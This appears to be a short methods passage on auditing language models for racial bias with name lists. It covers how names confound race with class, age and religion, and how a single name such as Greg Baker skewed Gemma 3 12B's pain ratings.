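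In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola defend using such names to signal race. They draw on an experiment with many aliases and on public records about real people with those names. Their evidence is about how people respond to names. Language models learn their associations from text, so researchers need to test them separately, for example with Black names that suggest different social classes but are equally recognisable.

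Comparisons between the name lists mix race with religion, ancestry and age, as well as class. The 50 White male names that Tonneau and colleagues took from Tzioumis include Shlomo, Mordechai, Stavros and Niall. The Black female names from the same source include Bessie, Mattie and Minnie, which were popular several generations ago. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) had people rate 336 first names on 26 characteristics and found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender.

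Using several names per group makes it easier to see when one of them is unusual. Young and Matthews used two names per group in their first six cases. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, mostly because of its ratings for one name, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the gap between White men and the other groups would have looked larger.
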